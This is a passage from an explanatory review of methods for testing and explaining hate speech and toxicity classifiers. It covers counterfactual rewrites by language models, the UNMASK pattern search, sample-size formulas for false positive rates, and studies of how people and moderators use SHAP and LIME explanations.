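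*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps some words unchanged, removes the others and has a language model fill the gaps. On HateXplain, its explanations agreed with the words people had marked much better than LIME's did, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The method also instructs the language model to choose half of its fillings to push the prediction towards another label, so a change in score can come from the new words as much as from the loss of the old ones.

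Swapping the word for another keeps the grammar intact but can change the correct label. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first uses the word as an insult, and call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. When they trained a toxicity classifier to score a text and its swapped version alike, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, so the classifier had learned to ignore a word that mattered.

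They therefore recommend focusing the test on harmless texts, where the group's name is less likely to decide the correct label. *TIDE* (2023) similarly limits its swaps to labels that identity should not affect. Even with this restriction, replacing "black power" with "white power" can give a harmless reference a very different meaning, and "cisgender athletes" still brings up the subject of transgender athletes.

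Fryer and colleagues also ran their usable edits through Perspective. Its toxicity score fell by an average of 0.08 when they swapped Islam for Christianity, 0.15 when the language model rewrote the comment and 0.17 when they deleted the words. They suspect that Perspective treated all references to religion as somewhat toxic, which swapping one religion for another would not reveal. But the three averages cover different comments because each method failed on different ones, and deletion succeeded mostly on the easy ones.

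Rewriting can replace several references at once. In one comment, the language model replaced "Muslim" with "American" and the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court. The result is fluent but is now about American politics, which could also affect the score. In another comment, people "born transgender" became people "born left-handed".

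Language models also tidy up text when they rewrite it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began. GPT-4o corrected the typos too, and one review's score from a model that rates text quality rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A researcher who compared the two versions would have wrongly concluded that the scoring model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel.

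Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compare the two rewrites. The restored review also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared. The method gives the right answer on average if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. It also gave a stable, near-zero estimate of how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier's score, which should not depend on length.

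For a hate speech detector, the second rewrite would have a language model put the mention of Muslims back into a neutral text. Fryer and colleagues avoided adding such mentions to neutral text because the model might also add stereotypes. A developer who uses the double rewrite must therefore have people read the restored versions before trusting the scores.

The opposite edit keeps the suspicious word and changes the rest of the text until the correct label flips, as in some of HateCheck's contrasting sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses such edits for retraining. A language model changes the subject, action or setting around a suspicious word pair, so that the pair appears with conflicting labels and no longer predicts either one.

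### UNMASK, from proposed patterns to retraining

These tests need a suspicion to start from. *UNMASK* automates the search as well as the test, using GPT-4o to propose patterns and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to check its work. On Civil Comments, its developers ran it as follows:

1. GPT-4o read batches from a sample of 5,000 comments without their labels and proposed surface patterns. Each pattern came with a rule that a computer can run, such as "true if the comment contains any word on this list". This produced 1,695 candidates.
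2. Qwen3-32B checked the rules against the comments that had inspired them, and GPT-4o corrected the faulty ones. After the software had merged near-duplicates, 223 were left.
3. A statistical filter kept patterns associated with a label. The odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it, had to be at least 1.5. The association also had to reappear in a part of the sample that the developers had set aside. The ten best patterns went forward.
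4. The developers looked at comments that contained a pattern but did not have the associated label. A pattern passed if the classifier predicted that label more often for these comments than for a control group without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrote comments to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The rule confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without knowing what it was supposed to be. A pattern counted as used if the rewriting lowered the label's probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.
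6. The same rules sorted the training comments into groups by pattern and label. The developers drew equal numbers from each group and retrained the classifier's last layer on them.

A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted Civil Comments edits and agreed that 49 had kept their label.

All ten patterns passed the test on both BERT and RoBERTa, and six contained identity terms. The table shows the percentage-point drop in the probability of "toxic" for six of the ten.

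| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

These figures are upper bounds, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns it found in a comment at once. If a comment called Muslims stupid, the religious keyword and the insult were each credited with the whole drop. In a stricter test, GPT-4o had to remove one pattern and leave the others. Nine of the ten patterns, all except interjections, still passed on BERT.

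The 43-point drop for religious keywords is also not a false positive rate. To fall that far, the average probability must have started at 43% or higher. The comments therefore can't have been typical harmless mentions of religion unless BERT misclassified a very large share of such mentions.

Retraining gives better evidence of harm. The developers divided the test comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. In earlier work, the same retraining method reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

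The search for patterns contributed to this result. When the developers replaced GPT-4o's patterns with single words chosen by their association with the label and applied the same filter, worst-group accuracy reached only 68.2%. Without the filter, the ten words most strongly associated with the label were all insults, so a developer reading that list would have found no identity terms.

With another retraining method, *UNMASK*'s patterns did worse than the single words, at 66.0% compared with 69.3%. For all eight identities, the retrained classifier was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Like the classifier trained on swapped texts, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse.

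### Why use is not the same as misuse

The largest drop came from removing insults, which most people would call a real sign of toxicity. But *UNMASK* lists them as a spurious feature and balances the retraining data so that they no longer predict the label. Removing the insults shows that the classifier relied on them, but doesn't show that it was wrong to do so.

The experiment could support a narrower criticism of the classifiers. If the rewritten comments were still toxic, the 67-point drop means that the classifiers often fail to recognise toxicity without an obvious insult. That would be a reason to add examples of subtler abuse to the training data, rather than to teach the classifiers that "idiot" is uninformative.

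The developers also ran the pipeline on two collections of film reviews, where it found patterns such as "superb" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns they could test changed BERT's predictions significantly, and the average drops were below 1 point. They say this is to be expected because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to measure. But insults express toxicity in much the same way, and removing them had a very large effect. A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still contained enough other evidence of the reviewer's opinion. The test used only one training run of one model, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

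The contrast is clearer in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that passed the statistical filter, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One of the three that only BERT used was a first sentence with a word like "is" or "there" followed by a second with "no" or "none", which BERT used as a sign of contradiction. Because both models learned from the same data, the association in that data could not have shown which of them relied on it. Toker and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models followed the effects built into their data, while GPT-4o reacted very little to changes in demographic details.

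The tenth pattern, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 10, but failed on both models. The test was too small to support *UNMASK*'s reading of this failure as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed on BERT. The developers had only 27 pairs of texts, which by their own estimate gave them about a one in three chance of detecting an effect that size.

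### From a suspicious word to a false positive rate

A developer who suspects "Muslim" can avoid much of the argument about legitimacy by testing harmless posts and counting false alarms. Whatever role the definition of hate speech gives the word, it doesn't justify flagging a post that is not hateful. The procedure could go like this:

1. Write down the claim, here that mentioning Muslims makes the detector flag more harmless posts, and fix the threshold that the platform uses. As Fryer and colleagues point out, users notice a change in score only if it crosses the threshold.
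2. Collect new posts that contain the word, and have at least two people pick out the harmless ones without seeing the scores. The posts behind the ranking are a poor choice, because "Muslim" may have ranked high in them partly by chance.
3. Have a language model rewrite each post without the reference to Muslims, then rewrite the result with the reference restored.
4. Before running the detector, discard any post whose rewrites are unnatural, are no longer harmless or have changed the meaning too much. Also check that the reference is really gone from the first rewrite and back in the second.
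5. Run the detector on all the versions and compare its decisions post by post.

Suppose 400 posts survive the checks, with these invented results:

| Version | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 15.0% |
| Reference removed | 28 | 7.0% |
| Reference restored | 48 | 12.0% |

The fairer comparison is between the two rewrites, which gives a difference of 5 points. Comparing the original posts with the first rewrites gives 8 points, but rewriting alone lowered the rate by 3 points, perhaps because the language model corrected spelling or softened the tone.

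The uncertainty depends on the posts for which the decision changed. Let *b* be the number flagged only with the reference, *c* the number flagged only without it, and *n* the number of posts. Then

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

If *b* is 26 and *c* is 6, the difference is 20/400, or 5.0 points, and the standard error is 1.4 points. The 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 2.3 to 7.7 points. The developer can report that mentioning Muslims raised the false positive rate on these posts, probably by 2 to 8 points.

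With 100 posts and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.5 to 10.5, and the developer could not rule out that the word had no effect. To plan the sample, they can use

*n* = (1.96 / *m*)² × (*d* − Δ²)

where *m* is the margin of error they will accept, *d* is the expected share of posts for which the decision changes, and Δ is the expected difference. For a margin of 2 points, with *d* at 8% and Δ at 5%, they need about 745 posts. They should collect more than that, since many edits will fail the checks. At the 62% success rate of Fryer and colleagues' rewrites, 745 usable posts would take about 1,200 originals, although newer language models may well do better.

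The formula assumes that the posts are independent. If the developer makes several versions of each post, such as by also swapping in "Christian" and "Jewish", they can instead draw random samples of posts with replacement, keeping all versions of a post together, and recalculate the difference each time. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses 2,000 such resamples to calculate intervals for language models that moderate content. A developer who tests 20 suspicious words also has to correct for the number of tests, as with rankings.

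Hu's benchmark combines seven datasets, each with about 100 harmless texts. That is enough to show large differences between models, such as Llama-3.1-8B flagging 85% of harmless texts and OLMo-2-7B flagging 10%. But with 100 texts, even a single rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too wide to detect a 5-point effect from one word. OLMo also missed 54% of the harmful texts, so a developer should also test a detector on hateful posts about Muslims before choosing it for its low false positive rate.

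## Whether people can spot a bad detector from its explanations

Someone has to notice a suspicious word before a developer can test it. Even a faithful explanation doesn't help a reader who misunderstands it, and experiments with readers have had mixed results. People are good at spotting words that are obviously unrelated to the label, but have more trouble with words related to the subject, which are common in hate speech detection.

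### Choosing between two classifiers

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes two classifiers trained to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages came from the same discussion groups as those in ELI5's tutorial. One classifier was trained on the original messages, and the other on a version from which the researchers had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts. They tested both on 819 web pages about each topic.

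| Classifier | Accuracy on discussion-group messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test score would pick the worse classifier. The participants were crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six messages, with up to six highlighted words per message for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. In all four versions of the experiment, each with 100 people, participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier.

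They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The choice of messages also mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues gave each word an overall importance of

*I*ⱼ = √( Σᵢ |*W*ᵢⱼ| )

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight of word *j* in the explanation of message *i*. Their software then picked messages one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation added the most importance not yet covered. People who read these messages chose better than people who read random ones. An auditor with time to read only a few explanations could select posts in the same way.

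Several conditions made the task easy. The original classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The workers also saw the two classifiers side by side and knew they had to choose one. An auditor usually has only one detector and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

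A third experiment in the paper used a single classifier, but with photographs. The classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 27 graduate students whether they trusted it. Ten did before seeing explanations, and three did afterwards. Almost half the students (12) mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing any explanation, and 25 did afterwards.

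### Removing what looks wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to repair the worse text classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words to delete. The researchers retrained a classifier for each worker, gave each new classifier to five more workers, and repeated the process once, ending with 250 classifiers. A chain of three workers took just under 11 minutes and removed about 200 words when the software chose the messages. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know about those pages.

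The workers also largely agreed on which words to pick. Of the 200 words, 174 were picked by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. They would probably agree less on a word like "Muslim" in a hate speech detector, where people can reasonably disagree about whether it belongs.

A neural network responds to phrases as well as single words, so deleting words is a less natural way to repair it. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch off parts of the network instead. Each convolutional network in the study had 30 features, which each responded to certain phrases of two to four words. The researchers drew a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers said which label the cloud fitted, and the researchers switched the feature off if the majority's answer differed from the way the network used it.

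The network's last step normally calculates

*p* = softmax(*Wf* + *b*)

where *f* lists the strengths of the 30 features, *W* holds their weights, *b* is a constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. To switch off a feature, the researchers set its weights to zero. They then retrained the last step on the original data with those weights fixed at zero.

For the messages about atheism and Christianity, about 14 of the 30 features were switched off based on the workers' answers. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the discussion-group messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been people's names, including "Keith", which also ranked high in ELI5's weight table.

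In both studies, which used text, people's judgements about explanations helped with debugging. But the better classifier scored lower on the original kind of test, so a developer would have seen the improvement only on texts from another source.

### Two ways to misread a relevant word

The same procedure failed to reduce gender bias in an abuse detector. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained their networks on the Waseem tweets, in which texts about women are disproportionately abusive, and told the workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either label. They measured bias as Dixon and colleagues had, by adding up the gaps in error rates between groups. After they switched off 12 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers, gender bias increased both on these tweets and on a separate set of Wikipedia comments.

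Many of the features still in use responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible". The workers could reasonably label that phrase abusive, but these features also tied abuse to the mention of girls. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't explain why the bias grew. Retraining may have given these features more weight once others were gone.

The researchers then had one annotator switch off every feature that involved gender words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features. The bias fell on both datasets, except that gaps in false positive rates on the Wikipedia comments stayed about the same. But the networks' F1 scores also fell, by about 4% on the tweets and 1% on the comments.

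The crowd workers' rule was too lenient and the annotator's was too strict, and a reader of a SHAP ranking can make either mistake. Suppose a slur and the word "women" both get an average SHAP value of +0.4 in the posts that a detector flags, and a developer counts how it treats all posts with each word:

| Word | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
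| Slur | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| "women" | 95 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1% |

The detector flags every harmless use of the slur, including quotations and uses by members of the group itself. It nearly always lets harmless mentions of "women" through, and it needs that word to recognise attacks on women. Someone who reads only the ranking would keep the faulty rule about the slur, which looks reassuring at the top of the list, and remove the useful rule about "women", which looks alarming there.

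Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their simulations by marking a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and assuming that the simulated users could recognise and discount them. That assumption is reasonable for "Posting", but an auditor is still trying to find out whether "women" deserves trust. For a word like that, the detector's errors on labelled posts are a better guide than people's opinions about whether the word looks relevant.

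### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Professionals can also misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a model whose plots show each feature's effect directly. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, which were tables rather than text.

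For example, researchers changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, as careless handling of missing data might do. The model learned to predict high incomes at that age, and only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One SHAP user ran tests on the data, found the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" SHAP had correctly reported what the model used, and the tests showed the same pattern because the mistake was in the data.

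Only three participants noticed that two features contained the same information and that the importance was split between them. Readers of a text classifier's explanations would have to notice the same thing about "Muslim", "Muslims" and "Islam". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six kinds of problem, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it or more likely to voice suspicion. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave the model a low rating for deployment. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and about 2% could do so for the global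 ranking.

More experienced participants were more cautious about deployment, and SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the other tool did. These results may not fully apply to text, since most people understand a highlighted word more easily than a plot of ages. But people can also more easily invent a convincing reason for a familiar word's score.

Readers sometimes cannot make out the words in an explanation. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, drew SHAP and LIME plots for hate speech and offensive-language detectors in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The underlying values were correct, but the standard plots put letters in the wrong order and, in the three languages that use Arabic script, broke the connections between them. When character-recognition software read 200 word labels per language, its character error rate was between 82% and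 98%.

A popular workaround did even worse in Urdu, with an error rate of 99.8%. A 2026 update to the plotting library fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian, but it reversed the text in all four languages for anyone still using the workaround. An audit team needs someone fluent in the language to check the plots before the team uses them.

### What makes an explanation seem trustworthy

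Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared how people respond to global and local explanations. They asked 42 people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations of a classifier's predictions. Two kinds of explanation were global. They described a simple model trained to imitate the classifier on all reviews. The other two, LIME and anchors, were local and explained predictions for individual reviews. The user study did not include SHAP.

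| Explanation | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Chosen as most trustworthy, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (global) | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree (global) | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME (local) | 2.55 | 2 |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that global explanations are more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical, where "practical" means helping people answer quickly. Anchors did best by this measure, and the more local explanations generally did better than the global ones. However, people saw different reviews with and without explanations, so some of the difference in speed could come from the reviews.

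The participants' comments suggest that they trusted words that seemed related to films and reviews. Because they were judging plausibility and the study had no deliberately faulty classifier, the results can't show whether the global explanations deserved their trust.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) provides firmer evidence for global explanations because it measured what people could do with them. Participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident, first practising with highlighted words and then working without them. Those who had seen the weights of a linear classifier lowered its confidence more than those who had seen no explanation. For a BERT classifier, popular local explanations gave no such advantage, but the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help.

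This result suggests that people should not rely on a few highlighted posts to learn how a detector behaves. It doesn't directly support using SHAP's bar chart, which ranks words by averaging local values. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls such rankings "makeshift" because the local methods behind them were not designed to describe a whole model.

### Helping moderators

Human moderators still make many of these decisions. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a report in which the social network X said human moderators were involved in 99.75% of more than two million hate speech removals in 2024. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that explanations like SHAP's can support moderators, but it did not test this with moderators.

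In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had people judge social media posts with advice from an unreliable model. Highlighting the words that influenced the model had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model, but it did reduce the mental effort of the task. A moderator could find highlights helpful without getting better at catching the detector's mistakes.

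Written reasons can help more, if they are correct. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts, 20 of which were difficult. Experts wrote explanations that named the targeted group and described the stereotype, or explained why the post was harmless. These explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the difficult toxic posts and 7.7 on the difficult harmless ones. Explanations by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on the difficult toxic posts.

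GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of those ten posts, and the wrong ones could mislead people. When one described a toxic post as harmless, only 39.8% of the workers who saw the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. Current language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but people may also be less alert to the ones that remain.

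Some workers saw only the name of the targeted group, which is close to what they would see if SHAP highlighted "Muslim" alone. Seeing the name did not help them judge more accurately whether a post attacked the group, and their median time per post rose from 10.6 to 14.6 seconds. They were more likely to find the task mentally demanding than workers who read a full explanation (56% versus 41%).

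Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) studied 25 professional moderators from Snapchat in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third without explanations, a third with the general text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with passages in the post labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for instance, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

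The general text made no difference to speed. The labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, which is about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower, but those three had started with the labelled passages and may still have been getting used to the task.

Accuracy did not change significantly. Calabrese and colleagues had included harmless posts presented as violations (10% of the total) and hateful posts with wrong explanations (another 10%), and accuracy did not fall on these either. This is encouraging evidence that experienced moderators don't simply follow the tool. But the best available model was too inaccurate to provide the explanations, so the researchers used human annotations that they had improved by hand. A platform that uses SHAP can't assume it will get the same benefit, because SHAP does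 not label words as the target or the attack.

Highlighting can also conflict with protecting moderators from distress. *HateBuffer* hides the target and softens offensive expressions, and moderators can click to see the original words. An attribution display would instead draw attention to the worst words first. A platform could keep the highlights hidden until a moderator asks for them. Before deciding whether to show them, it could also compare moderators' accuracy with and without highlights on posts that the detector gets wrong.

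### Explaining a removal to a user

A user whose post was removed needs to know which rule it broke. SHAP values describe what raised the detector's score rather than which rule was broken, and they are especially unhelpful if a moderator made the final decision for another reason. A notice that highlights "immigrants" could suggest that the platform forbids any mention of immigrants. The moderator should identify the attack and its target, as in Calabrese and colleagues' labelled passages, and check that the stated reason is the one they acted on.

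Publishing the detector's global word list as well could help abusive users learn which words to avoid, since people in the editing experiment were able to use such lists to make a classifier less confident. The local explanations of BERT did not help people do this, which suggests that highlights in a single notice would reveal less.

SHAP may be more useful to the person who reviews an appeal. If SHAP attributes most of an apparently harmless post's score to a group's name, the reviewer can replace the name and rerun the detector to check whether the name caused the flag. The reviewer still has to judge the original post against the rule, because a post can be a threat even if the detector flagged it for the wrong reason.
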